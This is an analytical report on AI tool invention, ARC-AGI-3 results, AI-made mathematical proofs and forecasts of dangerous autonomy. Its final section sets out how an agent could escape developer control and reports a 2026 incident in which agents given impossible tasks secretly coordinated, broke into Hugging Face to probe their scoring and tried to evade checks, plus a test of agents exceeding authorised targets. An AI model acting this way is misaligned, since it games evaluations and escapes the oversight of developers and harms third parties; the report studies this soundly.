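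Developers can put a milder hint in an agent's standing instructions. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compares five ways of giving tools to agents that do office work. One encourages the agent to package reusable steps as new commands, but doesn't require it. An agent that does so is choosing to follow someone else's suggestion.

### An arena built for animal experiments

Researchers can also put an agent in a simulated physical world. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a small virtual arena with simple physics and seven classes of objects, where an agent can move around and push things. Experimenters can use it to recreate tests designed for animals. The arena's creators used it for a competition called the Animal-AI Olympics.

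*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), a later paper with the same main title, describes a collection of 300 tasks, each in three variants. It compares children aged six to ten with agents that learned by trial and error, some of them over 25 million steps. The children did significantly better than the best systems from the competition. Causal reasoning, the category closest to the hook task, was one of three that were hard for both the children and the agents.

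*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) compared language models in the arena with 59 children and the ten best competition entries. The children did better than the models at every level, although the ranges overlapped at four of them. The models never beat the competition entries. They did about as well at four levels, but success there was so rare that the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference.

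The comparison with children is more informative, because the competition entries had trained in the arena and the children had not. But the children had spent years moving around the real world, so the models' failures could come from trouble with steering as much as with reasoning. These models are also long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do at the end of 2026.

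Animal-AI can test whether an agent finds a new use for an object, such as pushing a box into place to reach food, but not whether it would think of making a hook, because the agent can't reshape objects.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can discover both the rules and the goal of a game by playing it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI tests, released it in March 2026 and described it in a technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning a level. An easy first level introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

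The games contain no words or numbers, and their designers tried to make them unlike existing video games. The designers wanted players to rely on basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and can collide, rather than on anything they had read.

To score each level, the examiners divide a human benchmark number of actions by the agent's number and square the result. If the benchmark is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The examiners also stop an agent that takes more than five times as many actions as the human median.

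Even an agent that only just met that limit on every level would score about 4%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so it must have failed to finish most levels.

The foundation says that people can solve every environment. It tested each one on ten people and kept it only if at least two completed every level, though in many environments six or more did. A typical person may still be unable to solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public environments.

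Solving such a game doesn't always require much insight. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that kept a map of the states it had reached and explored them systematically. Without any training, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in a preview version and did much better than agents based on leading language models. The released version rewards this approach less because its scoring penalises wasted actions.

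### From under 1% to 100%

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models, respectively. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that the best result on the official leaderboard was still only 1.5% as of 30 June. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
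|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The July scores come from The Decoder, a technology news site, and the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the foundation's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and gives the score for Claude Fable 5.2 in another post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

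GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs, a smaller team, won the foundation's open competition with a score of 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. Entrants could design their systems for these games, so this result is weaker evidence of general inventiveness than a similar score from a general-purpose model would be.

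### A hint or a better workbench?

OpenAI's models scored much higher with the adapted setup, which changed what information from earlier moves was available to them. Before each move, a model writes private reasoning about what to do. OpenAI found that the official setup discarded this reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and brief notes. The official setup also deleted the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

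The adapted setup keeps the private reasoning and, when the history gets too long, replaces older material with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. With these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different games.

Neither setting is a hint, because neither contains any information about the games. The foundation's own research shows the effect of a real hint. It hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tried the scaffolds on other games. A scaffold built at Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the score in another game stayed at 0%. The scaffold apparently supplied a strategy that worked in the first game but not the second. By contrast, better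 memory helped GPT-6 Astra reach a nearly perfect score across the whole test.

The adapted setup is more like better working conditions, though even that description may exaggerate the help. A child doing the hook task remembers what she has just tried, and nobody counts that as help. The people who tested ARC-AGI-3 could also remember their own reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and provides it in its products, so the standard setup removes something the models normally have.

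The standard setup is still useful for comparing different companies' models because every model gets the same one, so ARC Prize reports those results separately from results with other setups. Claude Fable 5.2's 79% can be compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, but not with Astra's 100%, which came from a different setup.

Memory explains only part of the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the average human tester with the two settings on, whereas GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the same kind of memory. GPT-6 Astra also did far better on the standard setup, where raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapted setup, it scored at least 98% at both effort levels. Extra reasoning probably helps most when a model has to work out the game again on every move.

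### What the winning models invented

GPT-6 Astra made something like a tool while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, though none of them requires the player to design one. According to ARC Prize, the model wrote down each game's rules in a compact shorthand of its own, which it used to keep track of the game and plan its moves. In one game, it used a line of abbreviations to record the level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of several mechanisms.

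If a notation counts as a tool, this is a modest case of tool innovation. The model had surely read many kinds of notation, but it devised one to suit an unfamiliar game without being told to. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the system impressive but says the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects it to work best where a computer can check the answers and to struggle more with open-ended real-world tasks.

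ARC-AGI-3 can't settle that question, because its games are much more clearly defined than most real problems. The player has only a few possible actions, knows that a solution exists, and can tell when a level is over. An agent looking for a new way to do a real job may have none of these advantages.

Training could also have helped the models. The foundation believes that companies' models had learned from puzzles like those in its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used the right number codes for the colours in those puzzles without being told them. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, and a company could generate many more for practice. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so practice wouldn't reveal their rules, but it could teach a model how to explore games of this kind.

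## Do the tool studies explain why AI abilities are uneven?

Most children can use a hook years before they think of making one, and AI systems have shown gaps that look similar, though the causes may be different. Alison Gopnik, one of the psychologists who gave children and models the teapot problem, has proposed that the gap in AI exists because language models pass on what people already know and don't discover anything themselves.

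The mathematics that AI models produced in 2026 shows that this claim is not true in general. Other explanations work better, especially the idea that models invent most readily where a computer can check their answers, but none explains every gap. The tool studies are more useful for distinguishing between these explanations than for providing one.

### A library or an inventor?

Gopnik calls language models "cultural technologies". In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, she groups them with writing, print, libraries and Wikipedia, which let people reach information that other people have created. The Templeton Foundation recounts her comparison of the models to stone soup, a folk tale in which villagers add carrots, onions and chicken to a pot of stones. The soup is good because of what the villagers add, not because the stones are magic.

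*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) also compares models with markets. A price compresses what many buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A model compresses a huge body of text in a similar way. Intelligent agents, by contrast, act on a changing world, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues think that making models larger will not turn them into such agents.

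Yiu and colleagues describe the difference in terms of imitation and innovation. Imitation passes knowledge from one person to another, whether or not it is true, while innovation produces new knowledge through contact with the world. They wrote in 2023 that models help people access existing knowledge but "are not innovators themselves".

This view leads to testable predictions. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data, and least accurate in rare or new ones. Yiu and colleagues expect models to have trouble finding out how an unfamiliar thing works, since that requires experiment. In their study, four-year-olds tried out blocks on a machine that lights up when certain blocks are put on it, and worked out which ones lit it up. Models that read a description of the children's trials struggled to draw the same conclusions.

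Models have since become good at learning by experiment, at least in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Mathematics is a harder test of the theory, because nobody has written down the solution to an open problem.

### Two discoveries

The invariant subspace problem concerns rules that move every point of a space at once. When a globe turns on its axis, for example, points in the plane of the equator move but stay in that plane. The plane is therefore an invariant subspace, a flat slice through the centre that the rule never moves anything out of.

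Mathematicians wanted to know whether every such rule has an invariant slice in a Hilbert space, which has infinitely many dimensions but keeps the ordinary geometry of lengths and angles. The rule must respect addition and scaling, and it can't stretch anything by more than some fixed factor. The slice must be closed, so it includes every point its own points get arbitrarily close to. The centre by itself and the whole space don't count.

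In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built rules with no invariant slice, but only in spaces with a looser geometry. In December 2026 a Claude model at Anthropic built one for Hilbert space, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Its rule shifts the contents of many small stacked blocks. If you start from any point except the centre, apply the rule repeatedly, then scale the results and add them, the sums can come as close as you like to every point in the space, so no smaller slice is invariant. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), an independent check, ran the formal proof through three separate checking programs, and the proof passed all of them.

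The other discovery concerns multiplying two square tables of numbers, called matrices, which computers do constantly. The textbook method needs about n³ multiplications for tables with n rows and n columns, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent of about 2.81 instead of 3, so doubling n multiplies the work by about seven. By 2024, researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected 2 to be the true limit.

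An internal OpenAI model proved that the limit is 9/4, or 2.25, which means doubling the size takes slightly less than five times the work. In October it showed that methods can get as close to 9/4 as anyone likes, and in November that none can beat it. The November proof supposes that a better method exists and uses it to shrink a network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. Repeating this would eventually make the network smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the better method can't exist.

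On the way, the model proved a new lower limit on the size of circuits that detect repeats in a list. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody had asked for this result, and that OpenAI didn't notice its importance until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

These discoveries count as inventions by the standard of the tool studies. People supplied the goal, as they do in the hook task, and the models had to work out how to reach it. The models also can't have copied the answers. Many experts on matrix multiplication favoured an exponent of 2, and two preprints from 2023, one of them by Enflo, claimed that every rule on a Hilbert space has an invariant slice. A system that only passed on what people had written would have been more likely to repeat those claims than to refute them.

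### Can the theory survive?

Defenders can accept both results and still call models cultural technologies. Farrell and colleagues had allowed that models might find connections in human knowledge that nobody had seen. One of them, the sociologist James Evans, had presented evidence for this at a 2021 workshop summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021). Programs that had learned from scientific papers could predict properties of materials that researchers had not yet discovered. When Evans tuned these programs to avoid questions researchers were already pursuing, they still produced promising hypotheses.

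The mathematician Nestor Guillen (2026) applies the theory to his own field in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*. He argues that mathematicians should be proud when a model produces a new mathematical idea, because the model draws on what they have built together. He wrote in September, just after AI-assisted breakthroughs on the equations of fluid flow but before either of the discoveries described above. He felt vindicated when one of the mathematicians involved in those breakthroughs gave much of the credit to earlier human work. He could defend the same view of Claude's counterexample by pointing to earlier work by Enflo and Read.

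But this defence applies equally well to people. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and nobody concludes that they merely transmit it. If turning old ideas into a new theorem counts as transmission, the theory no longer rules out anything a model might do.

Yiu and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty in 2023 when they proposed that if a model shows an ability, this suggests the ability can develop through imitation. By that rule, a model's success could never be evidence that it had innovated.

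A better reply is that people thought of the questions. The historian Dan Cohen makes this point about earlier AI solutions to open problems, many of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Cohen calls such work "normal science", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for research that fills out an existing framework. Choosing a question worth answering is a separate achievement, and neither discovery shows that models are good at it. But this is a stricter standard than psychologists apply to children, who are given the goal of getting the sticker.

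Other mathematicians consider discovery less central to their subject. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematics, and human understanding its product. Recent AI results have given people much to understand. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, explains the October result to other researchers, and Cătălin Badea has written a guide to Claude's counterexample. In these cases the models made the discoveries and people are passing them on, which is the reverse of what Gopnik's theory describes.

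The most sweeping version of the theory has held up worst. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (April 2025), Cosma Shalizi, another of Farrell's co-authors, writes that models are a new form of information retrieval and denies that they reason or plan at all. It is hard to see what a system could have retrieved to produce a 111-page proof of something that most experts didn't expect to be true.

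The remaining claim, about where models get their material, is surely right, since there would have been no counterexample without the mathematical literature. But it doesn't explain why a model that can settle the invariant subspace problem might choose a vegetable peeler to cut a cucumber into cubes.

### Four other explanations

Each of the explanations below predicts a gap in a different place, and each has a parallel in the tool studies.

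| Explanation | Where the gap should appear | Closest child or animal finding |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths follow the training repertoire | Between common and rare versions of the same task | Betty may have bent wire because crows bend sticks |
| Models invent where checking is cheap | Between tasks with a quick, reliable test of the answer and tasks without one | Moneypenny the cockatoo kept trying until a hook worked |
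| Models represent physical and spatial relations poorly | Between a problem in words and the same problem in pictures or objects | Young children copy a hook but rarely imagine one |
| Test demands hide competence | Between ordinary conditions and better ones that give away nothing about the answer | Babies who don't search for a hidden toy may know it is there |

**Repertoire.** The clearest evidence that familiarity matters comes from comparing tasks that differ in little else. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decipher coded messages. It got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was an unlikely one in the same code. McCoy's group later tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than GPT-4 on rare versions of tasks, but it still did better on the common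 ones.

This fits what Farrell and colleagues predicted and resembles the doubt about Betty. An observer who sees only the common version of a task can mistake a habit for a general skill. Familiarity can't explain how models solve problems that nobody has solved before, but it may help explain which ones they solve. *Mathematics and the LLM* (Gualtieri, 2026) describes working with a model as a Socratic dialogue with the entire mathematical literature. A system with that much background has more ideas to combine than any specialist does, just as a crow that already bends sticks has less to invent.

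If a program can check a model's answers, it can reward millions of correct ones during training without anyone reading them. When the model is working on a new problem, the program can also reject failed attempts so that the model can try again.

The successes of 2026 fit this well. In July, Claude Fable 5 refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a claim from 1939 about when certain formulas can be run backwards. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains that a single counterexample was enough. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified it by the next morning. The 9/4 proof is far too long to read and check overnight, but the model's result also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

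Models do less well without such a check. Early in 2026, a group of mathematicians set models ten problems from their own research for a project called First Proof. Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, says the models solved between six and eight, a range she gives because nobody has officially graded the answers. She also cites the mathematician Daniel Litt, who found the good solutions amid "an enormous amount of garbage". Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three papers in October because of a sign error. None had a computer-checked proof. A wrong proof does little harm if a program rejects it, but it can waste an expert's week.

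The hook task shows that being able to check a result easily isn't enough to solve a problem. Most young children fail the task even though they can see at once whether the bucket has come up. They rarely try reshaping the pipe cleaner, so they have few attempts to check. Moneypenny, who failed for about two hours before making a working hook, is a better parallel for a model that can make thousands of attempts.

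The effects of easy checking and repertoire are also hard to separate, because mathematics and programming have both a vast literature and good automatic checks. ARC-AGI-3 offers slight evidence for checking as the explanation. Its games are unfamiliar, but a player can tell when a level is over, and models went from almost complete failure to near-perfect scores within months. This evidence would be weaker if AI companies had their models practise on similar games, because that would have enlarged the models' repertoire.

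**Physical and spatial relations.** This is the oldest of the four explanations. Millhouse and colleagues cite the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was easier for computers to match adults on intelligence tests than to match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Melanie Mitchell argued at their workshop that it is a mistake to expect common sense from data alone, because children get theirs by interacting with the world.

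Some of the evidence from tool problems supports this. Yiu and colleagues asked DALL-E 2, an early image generator, to draw people solving household problems. It drew people using the usual tools reasonably well but couldn't show how an unusual tool would do the job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did much worse when Gjerde and colleagues replaced the names of objects with pictures. But GPT-4o did hardly any worse with pictures, so even in 2024 not all models had this weakness.

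The 9/4 proof is another difficulty for this explanation, because its central idea is geometrical. The number 9/4 comes from a tripod with three equal arms inside a triangle. A model can evidently work with spatial relations when they are given as symbols, so any remaining weakness probably lies in perceiving and handling real things. Children have nearly the opposite problem, since they can see and handle a pipe cleaner but can't picture the hook.

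**Test demands.** Here the evidence about models is stronger than the evidence about children. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in a digital signature scheme and in a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' prompts. In one, a researcher complains that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The researchers mostly used the prompts to tell the model to keep aiming for something worth publishing.

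Anthropic reports a similar case in Claude's work on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. Claude doubted that it could make progress, but it did after some encouragement. The company suggests that the model may have learned from its training text that open problems are hard and that AI is limited. If so, part of what the model had learned kept it from showing what it could do.

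The encouragement contained no mathematics, so Claude must already have been able to find the result. Encouraging children to try something different, or telling them that they can make something, hasn't clearly helped them invent hooks. This suggests that timidity explains more of the models' failures than of the children's.

But Anthropic's stories are a selected sample, since a company has little reason to publish a post about a model that still failed after encouragement. Better conditions also don't always help. Step-by-step instructions left GPT-5.2's score on CreativityBench almost unchanged, though the doubtful answer key makes that result hard to interpret.

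More than one of these explanations can also be true at the same time. A model might have learned the relevant mathematics from its training text, not make a full attempt because it predicts that it will fail, and succeed once a researcher encourages it and a program filters out its mistakes. Someone who sees only the final proof can't tell how much each factor contributed.

### How separate are the abilities?

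Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so their abilities are more closely related than the word "jagged" suggests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). Scores on the tests were positively correlated, and a single general factor accounted for much of the pattern. Psychologists find the same pattern when they give people a range of mental tests.

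A general factor is the single number that best predicts a model's scores on all the tests. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto did a similar calculation in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). One number captured about 80% of the variation between models on standard benchmarks, and three captured about 97%.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred three factors rather than one, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Three is still far fewer than 27, so the tasks were not measuring 27 independent abilities.

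These findings are compatible with large gaps between a model's scores on different tasks, because they concern only differences between models. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on algebra, and 10%, 20% and 30% on improvising tools. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one number per model predicts both scores. Yet each model is 60 points worse at improvising than at algebra. If there is a common factor, a better model will probably be better at both tasks, but the gap between them may not close.

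The common factor may also be due in good part to the choice of models. A sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones is like a sample of children aged three to eleven. Among those children, hook-making would correlate with reading, running speed and shoe size, because all of them increase with age. A psychologist who wanted to know whether hook-making depends on reading would compare children of the same age. Similarly, comparing models of similar size and date would be a fairer test of how separate their abilities are.

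Children can have a general ability and a specific gap at the same time. In Beck and colleagues' 2016 experiments, vocabulary, a rough measure of general intelligence, predicted which children would make a hook, but about half of the children didn't think of one.

Profile-based accounts describe abilities separately instead of using one number. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and scores each out of 10.

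By their count, GPT-4 scored 27 points out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning about new problems, 4 for vision and none for storing long-term memories. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, but its uneven scores show why a total can be misleading, since a system could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next.

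The profile also suggests that a few missing components can cause many scattered failures. A model that reasons well but has poor memory will still do badly at any task that requires it to build on what it has just learned. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's models scored much higher when they were allowed to keep their earlier reasoning. From the scores alone, their poor memory would have looked like poor reasoning.

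Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally for convenience and accept that other weights are possible. A more serious limitation for comparison with the tool studies is that inventing a tool isn't one of the ten. It would draw on several of them at once, including knowledge, reasoning and vision. If the hook task is any guide, testing these abilities separately won't show whether a model can combine them.

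### Where the comparison breaks down

Children tend to choose the right tool first, then copy one, and later invent one, so a psychologist who knows a child's age can make a fair guess at which ability comes next. According to Millhouse and colleagues, Gopnik sees childhood as a long period for exploring before adults have to use what they know. Models have no childhood, and nothing guarantees that their abilities will appear in a similar order, because developers may have changed a new release's size, training text and rewards all at once. In the Lomekwi game, larger models were often less likely to build the machine than smaller ones, whereas older children are more likely to make a hook than younger ones.

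Having a body matters in at least two ways. A child who thinks of a hook has to make it with her hands, while a language model only has to describe one. The child also learns what wire, string and rulers can do by handling them. A model learns this mostly from what people have written, and people seldom write down facts such as that a ruler will go through a cucumber.

A model's stored knowledge makes it hard to tell whether it solved a problem unaided. Measuring an innovation gap requires testing solvers who haven't been shown the answer. For most familiar problems, we can't be sure a model meets that condition, because its training text may contain the solution. Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty because nobody knows the answer beforehand, but they are useless for measuring ordinary resourcefulness.

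Finally, psychologists study individuals, and copies of a model are not individuals in the same sense. If 2 of 24 children make a hook, we learn something about how common the ability is among children of that age, but if a model succeeds in 2 of 24 attempts, we learn how reliable that one model is. Running it another thousand times would measure its reliability more precisely but provide no information about other models.

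Copying a model also makes a rare success more valuable. Abel never bent a wire, even though Betty made hooks in front of him several times. But when one copy of a model finds a method that works, its developers can give that method to every other copy the same day. An average success rate summarizes a class of children reasonably well, but a single success may matter more than the average for a model with many copies.

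## What do capability gaps mean for forecasting dangerous autonomy?

An agent that can't improvise seems unlikely to accomplish much without human help. To run copies of itself outside its developer's control, for example, it would have to obtain computing power, transfer its files, start a copy and keep it running, and it would probably meet problems that nobody had described to it. If it failed at any necessary step, the plan would fail. On this argument, forecasters should judge an agent by its weakest necessary ability, and tests in which agents fail to invent are somewhat reassuring.

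The argument holds for a single agent that tries one route once. But agents can try many times, share what they learn and look for other routes, so a gap in their abilities may delay dangerous autonomy less than it seems to. The length of the delay depends mostly on how fast the gap is closing, and forecasters disagree about that.

### The weakest step

Suppose a task has ten steps. An agent has a 95% chance of success at each of nine ordinary steps and an 8% chance at the tenth, which requires it to invent something. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing the task is

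0.95⁹ × 0.08 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Making the agent better at the ordinary steps would hardly help. With a 99% chance at each of them, it would still finish only 7% of the time.

These numbers are illustrative. The 8% is the share of four- to five-year-olds who made a hook unaided in Cutting and colleagues' 2011 experiment. Nobody has measured a comparable rate for an agent with a harmful plan.

The calculation also assumes that the agent gets only one try at each step. If it can notice a failure and retry each failed step once, its chance of finishing rises to 15%. But a long task can fail even if no step needs invention. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each of fifty ordinary steps would finish only 8% of the time, so failure at long tasks isn't in itself evidence of poor inventiveness.

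### Many attempts

A developer, or a criminal with enough computing power, can run thousands of copies of an agent, and some harmful plans need to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,200 succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

or about 70%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because copies of a model have the same knowledge and blind spots. Suppose instead that the model has a 1% chance of being able to solve the problem at all, and that if it can, each attempt succeeds 10% of the time. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%, but the chance of any success in 1,200 attempts is only about 1%. A forecaster who knows only the average can't tell these two cases apart.

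There is good evidence that failures are correlated. The nonprofit METR tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have failed all six on fewer than 2% of tasks.

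However, six failures don't prove that an agent can't do a task. An agent with a 5% chance of success per run would fail six times in a row about three-quarters of the time, yet it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,200 runs. Short tests therefore can't show whether success is impossible or just unlikely, and extra attempts help only in the second case.

Each attempt can also risk detection when someone is monitoring the agent. Suppose each failure has a 1% chance of alerting a person who then shuts everything down. An agent that had a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and kept trying would succeed before being stopped only about 9% of the time. Good monitoring can reduce the danger from repeated attempts more than a modest weakness in the agent does.

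### Sharing and detours

If one agent discovers the missing method and passes it on, the others no longer have to invent it. Suppose this raises their chance at the hard step from 8% to 87%, about the gain that four- to five-year-olds made after a demonstration of the hook. Their chance of finishing the ten-step task then rises from 5% to 55%.

The agent may also be able to avoid the hard step. If three ordinary steps could replace it, the agent would face twelve ordinary steps and finish 54% of the time without inventing anything. Some children likewise got the sticker without making a hook, by dragging the bucket up the tube with an unbent pipe cleaner. A psychologist who recorded only whether children made a hook would have wrongly concluded that these children couldn't get the sticker.

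| Illustrative case | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| One try at each step, with an 8% chance at the hard one | 5% |
| A second try at any step that fails | 15% |
| Three ordinary steps in place of the hard one | 54% |
| A shared method that raises the hard step to 87% | 55% |

Sharing a method doesn't always help, because the method may work only for the problem it was developed for. A detour isn't always possible either, because some plans have a step that nobody can avoid. Defenders can use this by protecting the steps that every route has in common.

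### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined the attack.

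Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible, though the test's designers didn't know it. The agents looked for another way to get a passing score, and that search led to the break-in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have broken in mainly to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The agents also divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances to get information for the group. The group reached milestones that no single agent could have reached.

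Agents that share their results can learn from each other's failures what to avoid, so later attempts have a better chance of success than earlier ones. This would not happen in 1,200 independent attempts.

But sharing messages can also spread a mistake to all the agents that read them, as it did here. The agents believed the scorer would check how they got their answers, and the group spent much of its effort on getting around this check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so simpler cheating would have worked.

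The incident is strong evidence that agents can start to cooperate without anyone telling them to, but it doesn't show how much cooperation improves their chances of success. Wijk and colleagues don't give success rates with and without sharing, so we can't confirm from their findings a jump as large as the one from 8% to 87%. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the records. One of them, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

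OpenAI later built a test to see whether agents with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorised to attack. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging about how Astra tends to behave, but the test provides little evidence about whether Astra could find an unauthorised route if somebody instructed or trained it to, which is what a capability forecast has to estimate.

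### How long are the tasks that agents can finish?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how agents are progressing towards longer tasks. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

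where P is the agent's chance of success and t is how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task at which the agent has an even chance. The number b sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. It means that the agent has an even chance at a task that would take a human expert two hours, and it usually finishes such tasks much faster than the expert.

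Horizons have grown faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

METR released an update with longer tasks in November. METR found that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. That is around the top of Cotra's range. Faisal also reports that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The earlier *METR Time Horizons* had found the same pace and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of one by November 2026.

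The horizons are imprecise. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make a horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

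But a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

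METR found that horizons in other fields have grown similarly to those in software but differ greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In its 2025 comparison, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The exact ratio is out of date, but it shows why a forecaster can't apply a software horizon to every step of a plan.

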